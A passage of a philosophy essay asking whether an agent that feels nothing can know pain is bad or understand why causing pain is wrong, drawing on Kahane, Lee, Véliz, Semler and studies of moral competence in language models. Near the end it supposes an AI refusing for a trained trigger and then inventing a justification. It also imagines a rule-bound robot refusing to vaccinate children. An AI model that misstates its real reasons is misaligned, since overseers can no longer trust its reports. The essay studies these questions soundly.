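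Browning's answer is that "explaining is not excusing; understanding is not forgiving" (quoted in Goodreads' *Ordinary Men Quotes*). According to LitCharts' *Ordinary Men*, he also thinks that without explanation we can only caricature the killers, which prevents a real moral reckoning with what they did. In a later lecture, *Revisiting the Holocaust Perpetrators*, Browning (2011) splits the question "Why did they kill?" into what motivated each killer, which may differ from man to man, and what in human behaviour in general makes such killing intelligible. An answer to either question can be true whether or not the person giving it approves of the killing.

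Levi may have been partly right about the psychology, though. *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*, by Miller, Gordon and Buddie, reports three exploratory studies in which people who first explained a harmful act were more condoning of the person who did it than people who only formed an impression of that person. In *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment*, 324 students read about a company's use of child labour, and those who also had to explain it condemned it less. But the paper concludes that people come to condone harm by producing justifications, excuses or apologies for it, not denials. Some of the students may therefore have become more lenient because they had argued the company's side, which a historian need not do.

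The chapter *Explanation and Condemnation* argues that we should expect people to condemn a wrongdoer less as they become better able to explain the wrong. Sometimes they would be right to, since a fuller explanation may reveal a real excuse. If it doesn't, they have become more lenient toward someone who is as much to blame as before.

An agent that feels nothing could not identify with the rival, so it would have the knowledge that Levi recommends without the understanding he warns against. But it also could not identify with the cook.

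### Levinas on suffering that serves a purpose

The cook's own question, about what could justify his pain, is the subject of *Useless Suffering*, an essay by Emmanuel Levinas, a philosopher who lost most of his close family when the Nazis murdered the Jews of Lithuania. Levinas attacks theodicy, the attempt to show that God is just despite the evil in the world. Theodicies may, for example, explain suffering as punishment for sin or promise that God will make up for it at the end of time. Levinas finds the same habit of thought in people without religion who believe in progress and trust that history's miseries lead to something better. He also mentions everyday versions, such as the ideas that suffering builds character and that fear of punishment makes people wise.

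Levinas thinks the twentieth century made all this impossible to believe. The suffering at Auschwitz was out of all proportion to any purpose anyone could propose for it. He quotes the philosopher Emil Fackenheim, who wrote that more than a million Jewish children died because of the faith of their great-grandparents. Levinas considers it odious as well as false to explain such deaths by the sins of the dead. He concludes more generally that "the justification of the neighbor's pain is certainly the source of all immorality".

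A scene in Levi's *If This Is a Man* shows what Levinas has in mind. After the guards have chosen which prisoners will go to the gas chamber, an old man named Kuhn loudly thanks God for sparing him. Beppo, who is twenty and has been chosen, lies in the next bunk. Kuhn's prayer implies that Beppo's death is part of a plan, and Levi writes that if he were God, he would spit the prayer out on the ground.

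Taken literally, Levinas's sentence would also condemn the nurse who changes the cook's dressings. She causes him pain every day and, if asked, would justify it by saying that his wounds would otherwise become infected. But she regards the pain as bad and would avoid causing it if she could. A visitor who says that the burns will teach the cook patience treats the pain itself as good for him. Levinas's objection seems right about the visitor, and I doubt that he meant it for the nurse. The objection also concerns what people say about someone else's pain, so it doesn't apply if the cook decides for himself that the burns have taught him patience.

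None of this limits what the informed agent can know. If the burns make the cook more patient, the agent will know it. Levinas can accept that as a fact about the injury's effects, and would object only if someone used it to justify the injury. Similarly, biologists say that pain makes animals protect their injuries, which helps explain why they evolved to feel it, but this explanation does not justify the pain in the cook's hands three weeks later, when he has already learned to keep them away from hot oil.

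## Whether one must feel pain to know that it is bad

The cook, his sister and his nurse all think that his pain is bad. The informed agent knows that they think so and can trace how each of them came to think it. It is less clear whether the agent can know they are right. This would be normative knowledge, and some philosophers believe that people get it by feeling pain.

### Kahane's argument

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, adapts Jackson's argument about Mary to ethics. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge. He uses this to argue against internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons depend on their existing motives. According to an internalist, someone in pain has a reason to ask for morphine because he wants the pain to stop, and he would have no reason to take it if he cared about nothing it could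 do for him.

Applied to Irene, the scientist who burns her hand after a lifetime without pain, an argument of this kind would run as follows:

1. Before the burn, Irene knows everything about people's motives, including what she would want if she burned her hand.
2. When she burns it, she learns something she did not know before, that this feeling is bad and that there is reason to end it.
3. If internalism is true, someone who knows everything about people's motives already knows what reasons they have.
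4. So internalism is false.

An internalist might object to line 2. The burn gives Irene a new desire, and with it a new reason, but she knew beforehand that she would want any burn to stop and would therefore have a reason to stop it. If she still seems to learn something, the internalist can borrow the phenomenal concept strategy and say that she already knew about this reason and now thinks of it in a new way, as a reason to end *this*. Kahane then has to show that she gains more than a new way of thinking. Jackson faced the same demand, and Kahane suggests that the debates in ethics and philosophy of mind may be more closely connected than people in either field would like.

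Kahane thinks that his argument also raises a problem for other theories on which value depends on people's attitudes. Mørch sees in it the beginnings of an argument against physicalism, because no physical knowledge seems normative in the same way, but does not develop one.

Internalism is compatible with the view that Irene knew less about the badness of pain before the burn than after it. In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee says Kahane argues that anyone who does not know how pain feels is not in a position to know that it is bad. If that is true, the informed agent does not know that the cook's pain is bad.

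### Taking other people's word for it

Long before Irene touched the stove, hundreds of patients had told her that pain was bad, and she had no reason to think they were lying. A man who has never had malaria can know from other people that it is bad, so it seems Irene could have known the same about pain.

Paul, who was born unable to feel pain but has grieved, can take "pain is bad" to mean that pain is like grief in this respect. An agent that has never felt anything has no feeling to compare pain with. In Rawlette's (2016) view, pain is itself an instance of badness, not just a sign of something bad, and feelings like it give words such as "bad" their basic content. If she is right, an agent that feels nothing only partly understands the sentence "Pain is bad". But people also call droughts and forged banknotes bad, so it is not obvious that the whole idea of badness comes from feelings.

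The agent must also decide whether to believe what people tell it. It cannot check their statements about the badness of pain against the badness itself, as it could check an almanac's tide tables against the tides. It does know that nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad. Lee points out that people agree about this much more than about most questions of value, and he thinks this is because they know how pain feels. Natural selection is a rival explanation. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they believed that pain was bad, whether or not the belief was true.

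Lee replies that an argument of this sort works only if we can conceive of the belief being false. He says that anyone who knows what a burn feels like cannot conceive of an experience that feels exactly like that and is not bad. But the informed agent does not know what a burn feels like, so it could not use this reply. As far as it can tell from its own experience, people might be as wrong about pain being bad as they once were about the Sun going round the Earth.

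This gives the agent some reason for caution, but it does not show that testimony is useless. Most of us believe mathematical theorems whose proofs we could not follow, because we trust the people who checked them. The agent could trust people about pain in the same way and, if they are right, it would know that pain is bad. Lee can accept this, because he claims only that someone who does not know how pain feels cannot learn that it is bad by the route he describes. Testimony would still not give the agent any idea of what is bad about pain.

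### Whether Irene gains only a dislike

Perhaps at the stove Irene just comes to dislike something and learns nothing about value. A woman who tries coriander for the first time and hates it has learned something about herself, not that coriander is bad, and people who enjoy it are not making a mistake.

Lee's example of a "hedonic invert" suggests that being wrong about pain is different from being wrong about morality. The invert's burns hurt as much as anyone's, but he concludes from how they feel that they are good. Philosophers have defended the possibility of perfectly rational people with dreadful moral beliefs, such as that killing for fun is permissible, but Lee knows of nobody who has defended the possibility of a perfectly rational invert. He thinks this is because the invert knows how his burns feel and draws the opposite conclusion from the one that knowledge supports.

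Someone who thinks Irene gains only a dislike can explain the invert differently. If a burn brings a desperate wish for it to stop, the invert is praising something he cannot stand. That would seem irrational even if "bad" meant no more than "unwanted". So we cannot decide what Irene gains without asking why pain is bad.

### Why pain is bad

A burn is bad partly because of its effects, such as infection and lost sleep, and an agent that knows all the facts can trace these as well as anyone. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, imagines a case without bad effects. A torturer drills into a man's tooth for two minutes, but promises to repair the tooth and wipe the man's memory afterward. The man is too tough to be frightened. Mitchell thinks those two minutes are still bad for the man, because the pain is unpleasant.

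People enjoy some pains, such as the burn of a hot curry or a deep massage. Lee replies that if these are good, they are good at least partly because of how they feel, so they do not count against his view that the feeling of an experience explains its value. Leknes and Bastian list further benefits of pain, including the chance to make amends for a wrong. But *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* points out that people can make amends by going through something only if it is unpleasant.

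Philosophers who agree that unpleasant pain is bad in itself disagree about why. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, starts from two claims that he thinks have strong support. One is that pain is bad only when the person dislikes it. The other is that someone could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, as lobotomy patients seem to.

Philosophers have long disputed whether someone can feel pain without disliking it. Gilbert Ryle called pain a sensation that we "ordinarily dislike having". Kurt Baier objected to the word "ordinarily" because he thought we call a sensation a pain only if we dislike it. In *Pain and evil*, Hare (1964) wrote that he believed he had once had a bare sensation of pain that he did not dislike. He also warned against treating what we cannot imagine as impossible. He could not imagine what electric torture would be like, but someone could still inflict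 it on him.

Together, Kahane's two claims seem to favour subjectivism about pain, the view that pain is bad only because the person wants it to stop. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that the sensation is bad even when the person doesn't mind it, but then something bad would be happening to a lobotomy patient who has the sensation and is content. Kahane suggests instead that the bad thing is the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it.

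The two views have different consequences. Suppose the cook wants today's pain to stop but doesn't care at all about the pain of tomorrow's dressing change. According to the subjectivist, his reasons come from what he wants, so tomorrow's pain gives him no reason to arrange for morphine in advance. Kahane thinks it does give him a reason, because the cook will be in a bad state tomorrow whether or not he cares about it now.

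Kahane admits that his suggestion looks odd if disliking a sensation is just wanting it to stop. The sensation is neutral by itself, and wanting something to stop, such as rain, is not terrible, so it is unclear why the two together should be so bad. He answers that the dislike is itself something we feel. He thinks philosophers have missed this because they treat all experiences as sensations, although emotions, desires and conscious thoughts can be experiences too. Pain can then be bad both because we dislike it and because of how it feels, since the dislike is part of how it feels.

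Kahane gives several arguments that the dislike is part of the experience. If it were not, two people could have exactly the same experience, and one could be in agony while the other enjoyed himself. Kahane does not think we can make sense of this. The lobotomy patients are not an example, because nobody has shown that their whole experience is the same as that of other people in pain. He also points out that people can be wrong about what they want, so if agony depended on a desire they did not feel, they could be in agony without knowing it.

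Kahane's last piece of evidence comes from a patient with a brain lesion who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The man wanted to get away from it but could not say what it was like. He seems to have felt the dislike with hardly any sensation. This is only one patient's report, so it illustrates Kahane's view but is weak evidence for it.

Other philosophers combine these explanations or replace them. *Pain's Evils* holds that pain is bad because it is unpleasant, because we dislike it, and because it undermines the self-control people need to run their own lives. The informed agent could observe that loss of control in the cook, who can't finish a phone call to his bank when his hands hurt most.

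According to David Bain's evaluativism, a pain is unpleasant because it represents damage to one's body as bad for one. The agent also represents the cook's burns as bad for him, or at least it has read that they are. Mitchell tests such accounts by finding another state that fits the description and asking whether it would be bad to be in. Registering damage does not seem bad in the right way, since people with pain asymbolia do so and don't mind. Adding a calm belief that the damage is bad for you does not seem to be enough either. Mitchell considers ways Bain could revise or defend his account, but he is not convinced that they work. By the same test, an agent that lists the burns as bad for the cook has recorded a harm but may still have missed what is bad about his pain.

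What the agent can know therefore depends on which theory is true. If the cook's pain is bad just because he wants it to stop, then his record, which includes every request for morphine, contains everything that makes it bad, but if the pain is bad because of how it feels, the record leaves out what makes it bad.

On Kahane's theory, an agent that has never felt pain but has other feelings may be much better placed to know that pain is bad than an agent with no feelings. He does not think that all unpleasant experiences share a single sensation. He compares being unpleasant to being coloured: red and blue look quite different, but both are colours. Someone who had only ever seen blue would still know what it is to see a colour. In the same way, Paul may know from grief what it is for an experience to be bad, though he has never had a burn that hurt.

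### Whether people can introspect badness

If badness is part of how pain feels, people may be able to notice it just by attending to their own experience. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the philosophy of motivation, normativity, and self-knowledge*, argues that we should take this idea seriously. He contrasts knowing that he was born in New Westminster, British Columbia, with knowing that he has a headache. He knows where he was born as anyone else could, from evidence and what people tell him, but he does not need evidence to know that his head hurts.

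Kinakin thinks we may know the badness of a headache as directly as we know the headache itself. People who take a painkiller want to end the pain because it is bad, and they seem to know that it is. On this account, Irene could not have had this direct knowledge before she was burned, because she had no pain to examine.

But it is hard to be sure what we learn from introspection. When the cook attends to his hands, he notices that they hurt and that he badly wants the pain to stop. He may also notice the pain's badness, or he may just judge that anything that feels like this is bad. Lee is sympathetic to the idea that we can introspect value, but he says most philosophers think we learn only about our mental states from introspection. According to Lee, François Kammerer and Nicolas Delon go further, arguing that because introspection can go wrong, we have some reason to question whether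 pain is bad at all.

Lee argues that the badness of pain is much harder to doubt than other things by asking us to imagine that a demon has caused all our experiences. We would have to accept that most of what we had seen was never there, but we would hardly conclude that our toothaches had not been bad. This is a good reason to think that the badness is in the experience and does not depend on anything being wrong with the tooth. It is weaker as a reply to Kammerer, who doubts that experiences are as they seem to us, whatever the outside world is like.

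Lee himself thinks that anyone who knows how extreme pain feels is in a position to know that it is bad, however they learned how it feels. Jackson thinks that a false memory of a burn would let the agent know how such pain feels. If both are right, the agent could know that pain is bad without ever having had a pain to introspect.

### From "is" to "ought"

Hume said that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* applies this to pain with the claim that someone's being in pain does not by itself imply that I should do anything about it. Lee discusses a version that covers value too, in which no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises.

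Suppose the informed agent knows only descriptive facts. It knows that the cook's hands hurt, that he wants the pain to stop, and that a dose of morphine would stop it. It cannot deduce from these facts that the nurse ought to give him the morphine, or even that anything bad is happening to him. It needs a further premise, such as that pain is bad. It knows that almost everybody accepts this premise, but that is only a fact about what people think. Subjectivists could offer the premise that whatever a person wants to stop is bad for him, but the agent cannot deduce that from facts about what people want either.

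If Hume is right, an agent that knew every descriptive fact could predict everything the cook will say about how terrible the night was, but could not deduce from those facts that the night was terrible. To reach that conclusion, it would have to accept some claim about value that it had not deduced from the facts.

But the agent may have good reason to believe something that it cannot deduce. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* notes that no rule of deductive logic connects a high fever with flu, but that it would be a gross misuse of logic to infer that fevers have nothing to do with flu. Lee makes a similar point about the gap between facts and values. Logic alone never takes us from "this is F" to "this is G" when F and G are different properties, yet nobody concludes that all properties are unrelated. Hume's followers therefore need more than the lack of a valid deduction to show that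 value is special.

Hume's gap also applies to people who have felt pain, because "it feels like this" is a description too. If no description implies anything about value, the cook cannot deduce that the pain in his hands is bad from how it feels. He must have learned that in some other way, perhaps by reflection, and the agent might be able to reflect as well as he can. So if the gap has no exceptions, it gives the cook no advantage over the agent. Those who think that feeling pain teaches us that it is bad have to say either that we observe the badness directly, as Kinakin suggests, or that facts about experiences can imply something about value.

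Lee takes the second option. He accepts that there may be a gap between descriptive facts and claims about what is obligatory, but he thinks there is none between how extreme pain feels and its being bad. He offers a determined sceptic little beyond suggesting that they press a hand against a hot skillet and then ask the question again. He also doesn't explain why the feeling makes the experience bad, but he says we can know that one kind of fact settles another without knowing why. For example, most people believe that the facts about particles settle the facts about tables, although philosophers disagree about why.

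A critic can agree that the cook knows his pain more intimately than anyone else does and still ask how intimate knowledge of a fact could become knowledge of a value. Lee would say that someone who keeps a burn clearly in mind will not find this an open question. They may be unable to settle this, since each thinks the other is overlooking something obvious.

If physicalism is true, Lee has another problem, because the agent already knows the fact about the cook's brain from which the badness is supposed to follow. Lee says that knowing this fact under a neural description is not enough, because one must also know what the experience is like. Loar and Papineau say much the same about Mary, and Lee's answer has the same drawbacks as theirs. But it does explain how two people could know the same fact about the cook when only one of them can see that it is bad.

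### Ranking pains from reports

Someone who knows that the cook's pain is bad may have no idea how bad it is. Lee thinks that if you know what an experience is like, such as drinking coffee or petting a friendly wombat, you know at least roughly how good or bad it is. The emergency nurses' low ratings show how rough such knowledge can be when the pain is someone else's.

"How bad" can also mean different things. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* notes that under a hedonistic theory of well-being, the severity of an illness depends on how much pain it causes. Under a desire theory, it depends on how far the illness frustrates what the person wants, and under an objective list theory, it depends on which valuable things the person lacks. A stiff hand that hardly hurts could be worse for a cook than a painful burn on his back, because he wants to hold a knife again. The comparison here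 is simpler if it covers only how bad pains are as feelings.

The informed agent could compare pains by using people's ratings. Imagine that 300 people have each had a migraine, a kidney stone and a severe burn, and have rated the pain of each from 0 to 10. Averaging the ratings could mislead, because one person's 5 may be another person's 8, so the agent compares each person's ratings only with one another. It finds that 240 people rated the burn above the kidney stone, and 270 rated the kidney stone above the migraine. This is good evidence that severe burns are usually the worst of the three and migraines the least bad, even if no two people use the scale in the same way.

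The agent could improve its ranking of pains by preferring ratings that people gave while they were in pain, since people seem to underestimate pain once it has stopped. It could also compare two pains that few people have both had by using a third. If people who have had both toothache and migraine usually rate migraine higher, and migraine ranks below kidney stones, then toothache probably does too. Someone who had felt all these pains but relied on his own memory would probably rank their effects on people in general less accurately.

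None of this requires the agent to have felt anything, or even to know that pain is bad. The agent could rank massages by how pleasant people find them in the same way.

### How many headaches equal one burn

A ranking gives the order of the pains but not the distances between them. Suppose that people rate a mild headache at 2 and a severe burn at 8, and that both last an hour. How many such headaches would be as bad as one burn? The answer depends on how badness increases with the rating, and the order of the ratings does not settle this. Here are three possibilities:

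| How badness increases | Badness of the headache | Badness of the burn | Headaches as bad as one burn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to the rating | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| With the square of the rating | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| By doubling with each point | 4 | 256 | 64 |

All three rank all pains in the same order, so the agent can't choose among the three by collecting more rankings. The rankings are also compatible with the view that no number of mild headaches would be as bad as one severe burn.

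The agent could ask people how many headaches they would accept to avoid a burn. If most said about 60, their answers would fit the doubling scale best. But the agent would learn only what people would choose. If pain is bad because people want it to stop, the strength of their preferences may be all there is to know. If it is bad because of how it feels, people can make bad trades, especially between pains they aren't feeling at the time.

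The comparison is even harder if the headaches belong to different people. Suppose 64 people each have a mild headache, and one man has a severe burn. Knowing how each of them feels isn't enough to tell whether the headaches together are as bad as the burn, because that also depends on how to add up pains in separate lives.

The cook has had plenty of mild headaches and now has severe burns on his hands. He would have no doubt that the burns are worse, but he could not say whether an hour of pain from them is as bad as 4 hours of headache, or 16, or 64. If the agent had felt both pains, it presumably could not say either.

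## Whether an agent that feels nothing can understand why causing pain is wrong

A person can know that the rival was wrong to throw the oil without working out how many headaches are as bad as a burn. The informed agent could know this too, if only because everyone says so. Moral understanding, however, requires grasping why the act was wrong. Paul could draw on his grief to do this, but an agent that feels nothing has no bad experience of any kind to draw on.

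### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a matter of what a person can do. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes the six abilities that Hills listed in 2009. Suppose that throwing the oil was wrong because it caused the cook terrible pain just to settle a grudge. Someone who understands this can:

- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it
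- give it in her own words
- conclude from the pain and the grudge that throwing the oil was wrong, or probably wrong
- reach a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as slamming an oven door on a rival's fingers
- supply the right explanation when she hears only that throwing the oil was wrong
- do the same for the oven door.

Taking someone's word that an act is wrong does not give a person these abilities. Suppose a waitress is hiding from a violent ex-husband, and the manager tells a new kitchen porter that it would be wrong to give anyone her address. The porter trusts the manager, so he knows that it would be wrong. The next day a man asks which nights she works, and the porter shows him the rota. If the manager had also told him the reason, he could have repeated it, but he would still have had to see for himself that it applied to the rota. The manager could have warned him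 about the rota too, but not about everything a stranger might ask.

Hills's list of six abilities doesn't mention feelings, and Semler says that none of them requires consciousness. But anyone who concludes that the rival did wrong because he caused terrible pain relies on the thought that pain is bad. If Kahane and Lee are right, an agent that feels nothing can at best take other people's word that pain is bad. So it might have all six abilities and still take the most important part of the explanation on trust.

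### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an agent that feels nothing lacks the understanding it would need to be responsible for what it does. A moral zombie behaves exactly as human beings do in moral matters but has no experiences. It gives to charity, defends vulnerable people, and insults and betrays others without feeling guilt. It can do good and harm, but a hurricane can too, so Véliz asks whether a moral zombie could be a moral agent, one we could rightly praise or blame. Although no algorithm can develop a passion for something such as French comedies, she thinks existing algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of their work, since people get hired, sacked and even jailed because of them.

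Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible for hurting people only if it understands what it means to inflict pain.
2. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing from experience what pain is like.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, so they do not know from experience what pain is like.
4. So algorithms are not morally responsible for hurting people.

Véliz thinks being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions, so she concludes that neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents.

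Véliz supports line 1 by citing Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Véliz says she can't prove line 3, just as she can't prove that rocks feel nothing, but she sees too little evidence that algorithms feel anything. Line 3 is true by definition for the agent in this section, so only line 2 still needs to be examined.

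Véliz imagines a woman who asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. She also imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the robot treats the person's struggle as an instruction and not a reason, partly because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. People, by contrast, have what she calls an internal moral lab, in which we imagine what an act would do to someone, flinch as we remember what pain feels like, and decide against it. For an AI that feels nothing, values would only be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance.

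This may well be how most of us see that we should not hurt people, but that does not mean it is the only way. Paul is a difficulty for line 2 if "pain" means bodily pain. He has never felt any, yet nobody would excuse him for throwing the oil by saying he couldn't have understood why that was wrong. If a woman told him he was standing on her foot, he would presumably move because it was hurting her.

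Véliz could accept this. She says we don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman in labour. She could also count grief as a kind of pain. Line 2 would then require only that an agent has felt something bad, and her conclusion about algorithms would still follow. But the example of the foot would support line 2 less well, because Paul responds to the woman's reason though he has never felt what she is complaining about.

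Some critics would say that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that algorithms follow instructions, which are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but sooner or later the robot would meet a case no one had planned for. This is a good objection to a robot that works from a list of rules, but a weaker one to a robot that can work out the exceptions for itself. Semler says of a similar argument that the problem would be how engineers program the machines, not the machines' lack of consciousness.

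Véliz considers her practical reply more important. She argues that if we blame algorithms, the people who design, commission and supervise them will escape blame and grow careless, and that locking a robot in a cell would just be for show. This is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence that an agent without feelings fails to understand why causing pain is wrong. We could also blame both the people and the machine, as we can blame both a guard who beats a prisoner and the officials who put him in charge.

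### Semler's robot

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The robot can have any capacity except consciousness. She argues that they could in principle succeed, because none of the capacities a moral agent needs depends on feeling anything. For example, she thinks a robot could have desires, which Véliz denies, if a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

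A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and the concept of pain looks especially hard for the robot to acquire. Semler compares it with the concept of sandpaper, which people can have without touching any, provided they know that sandpaper is rough. She accepts that pain has an aspect we can know only by feeling it. But when we think about other people's pain, she says, we use a third-personal concept, which the robot can have. The robot can know that people want their pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. She adds that nobody fully grasps any concept, so we shouldn't demand that the robot do so.

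Rodogno, a philosopher whom Semler discusses, thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that other people draw, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours affect people's moods, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler answers that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and what happens in their brains when it does. She might even guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Blind volunteers reasoned well about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, which gives this reply some support.

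Semler then argues that to respond to moral reasons, an agent has to notice what matters morally in a situation, treat it as a reason, and change its decisions when the reasons change. The robot could learn from a cry, a brain scan or another person's remark that someone was in pain. If the shortest way home would injure a bystander, it could treat the injury as a reason against taking that route. If it had to divide money between two people, it could change the shares after learning that one had stolen from the other.

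Véliz says that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel "the pull of reason". Semler replies that people sometimes decide well when they feel no such pull, or when their feelings pull them the wrong way. She cites Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not cloud their judgement.

An agent might respond to moral reasons without understanding them. Semler suggests a moral version of Searle's Chinese room, in which the man responds to moral reasons but doesn't know why they matter. To understand them, the robot would therefore also need the abilities Hills describes, and Semler sees no reason it couldn't have them.

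Sliwa objects to the view that moral understanding consists of these abilities. She argues that a person can know right from wrong without being able to explain it, and that feelings can show us more fully what makes an act wrong. But she also thinks people can reach moral understanding in several ways. Semler argues that the robot could use the ways that don't involve feelings, even if its understanding ended up less rich than ours.

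Aaltola argues that moral agents must share other people's feelings, not just represent them correctly. Psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share it, and she thinks this is why they fall short as moral agents. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand what is wrong with cruelty but not care. Alternatively, they may fall short because they are bad at controlling their own behavior.

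### The premise in dispute

Semler and Véliz agree that responsibility requires moral understanding, and Semler's robot feels nothing by design. They disagree about whether anyone who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. Véliz thinks an agent needs at least what Semler calls a kernel of consciousness, some experience of feeling good or bad from which to understand the rest.

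Semler argues that the kernel matters less than it seems to. Mel has been sad but never depressed. If she told a depressed friend that she therefore understood depression, the friend could reasonably object. A person who has never been a refugee can still see that being one matters morally. We can also understand why hurting an octopus is wrong, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler quotes Dror, who writes about oppression and thinks what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like".

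These examples show that we need not have felt the particular thing another person is going through, but they leave open whether we need to have felt something bad. Mel may still need her sadness, even if it isn't enough for her to understand depression. Semler admits that the people in her examples are conscious. She also says that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that something could is partly speculative.

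She thinks her opponents must explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad without having felt any, and why feeling pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality. Véliz could answer the second question by saying that someone who has suffered knows from her own case what it is for something to matter to a person, and can then see that a broken promise matters to the person who relied on it. She could answer the first by borrowing from Kahane and Lee and saying that the robot has only been told that pain is bad. It can explain that the rival did wrong because he caused terrible pain, but if someone asks what is so bad about terrible pain, it can only report that people find it unbearable.

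But the cook can't explain much more than the robot can. He would say that pain is bad because it feels like this, and Lee, who agrees with him, does not say why the feeling makes it bad. Every explanation stops somewhere, and the robot's stops one step before the cook's. If moral understanding consists in Hills's six abilities, the extra step seems to make no difference, because none of them requires it.

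Véliz therefore needs a stricter account of understanding, on which it matters whether someone can see for herself that pain is bad. It is reasonable to want one. We distinguished understanding why what the rival did was wrong from knowing that it was wrong because people can know such things on trust, and the robot still takes it on trust that pain is bad.

### A new kind of harm

Suppose doctors treat the cook's dread of the dressing changes with a new brain implant, and an agent that feels nothing manages the hospital's devices. The rival asks this agent to make the implant bring on the dread for ten minutes every night at three. This would cause no pain or injury, and nobody would find out. The agent knows much less than the informed agent, so some requests are new to it, including this one.

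The agent refuses. It says the dread would be bad for the cook while it lasted, even though nothing would damage his body. It adds that he has not agreed to it and that its only purpose is to make him miserable. The rival points out that a therapist brings on the same dread every Thursday. The agent answers that the cook asked for those sessions and that they are meant to make his nights easier. If he changed his mind, the agent would stop the therapist too.

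The agent has done about as much as Semler could ask. It has explained in its own words why the act would be wrong, extended the explanation to a harm without pain or injury, and shown which facts would change its decision. The case also removes one of Véliz's reasons for doubt. She expects an algorithm to fail in situations its programmers did not foresee, because it follows stand-ins for moral reasons. An agent that was only avoiding stand-ins such as pain, injury or tears would have seen nothing wrong with the rival's request.

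Véliz would still say that the cook's terror is not a reason for the agent, because the agent has never been afraid and so doesn't know what it would be doing to him. Better answers from the agent would not change her mind, just as better Chinese would not change Searle's. This doesn't show that she is wrong, but it means she can't use the agent's conduct as evidence and has to rely on line 2.

The agent's answers are also consistent with her view in one respect. It cited the badness of dread in its explanation, and it could have learned that dread is bad only from what people say and do. On Hills's account, the agent understands why the rival's plan is wrong, but on a stricter account, it understands why the plan would be wrong if dread were bad, and takes people's word that dread is bad.

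A sceptic might object that the agent didn't refuse for the reasons it gave. Perhaps its makers trained it to refuse any request for secrecy, and it found a justification afterwards. People do this too, and the objection would be serious for either. We could test it by asking the agent to keep a harmless secret, such as the nurses' plan for the cook's birthday. The result would not depend on whether the agent has ever felt anything.

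### What existing systems would have to show

Someone who rejects line 2 can still think that no existing machine resembles the agent in the example. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), supervised by Véliz and Hills, argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones lack moral understanding and mental states such as beliefs and desires. It also argues that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence that a moral agent needs. Semler concludes that it is wrong to hand moral decisions over to them even when their answers are accurate, because something that should be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. The thesis was completed in January 2025 and does not cover later models, but more accurate answers would not by themselves give a system beliefs or desires.

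Testing moral understanding in language models raises a problem like the one about the agent's real reasons for refusing. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published a roadmap for such tests in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Two models might both refuse the rival's request, one because the cook would be terrified and the other because the message contained the word "secretly". They would perform equally well, but only the first would show any moral competence.

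The roadmap identifies three obstacles to testing for competence. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model that has read thousands of essays about cruelty can repeat their arguments even if its answer does not depend on them. Second, moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and which ones matter varies with the context. So a test that changes one detail may not show what the model was responding to. Third, people disagree about morality, and companies offer the same models all over the world, so it isn't obvious whose standards a model should meet. The roadmap recommends combining adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence.

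Earlier tests did less to separate competence from performance. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) identify three shortcomings in existing research, including too much attention to verdicts and too little to reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also complain, in *Beyond Verdicts*, that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. By that standard, a model that refused the rival for a bad reason would still get full marks.

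A model that feels nothing could in principle pass every test on the roadmap, because Haas and colleagues define moral competence by which considerations produce an answer. Semler would take such results as evidence of moral understanding, whereas Véliz would say that they left out what matters most. For some purposes, people may not need to settle this disagreement. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's co-authors works, gives the example of a hospital that wants a model to decide who receives an organ transplant. Before relying on the model, the hospital would need to know that it will still give good answers for patients unlike any in its tests. Haas and colleagues think that moral competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

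## Whether understanding suffering requires being moved by it

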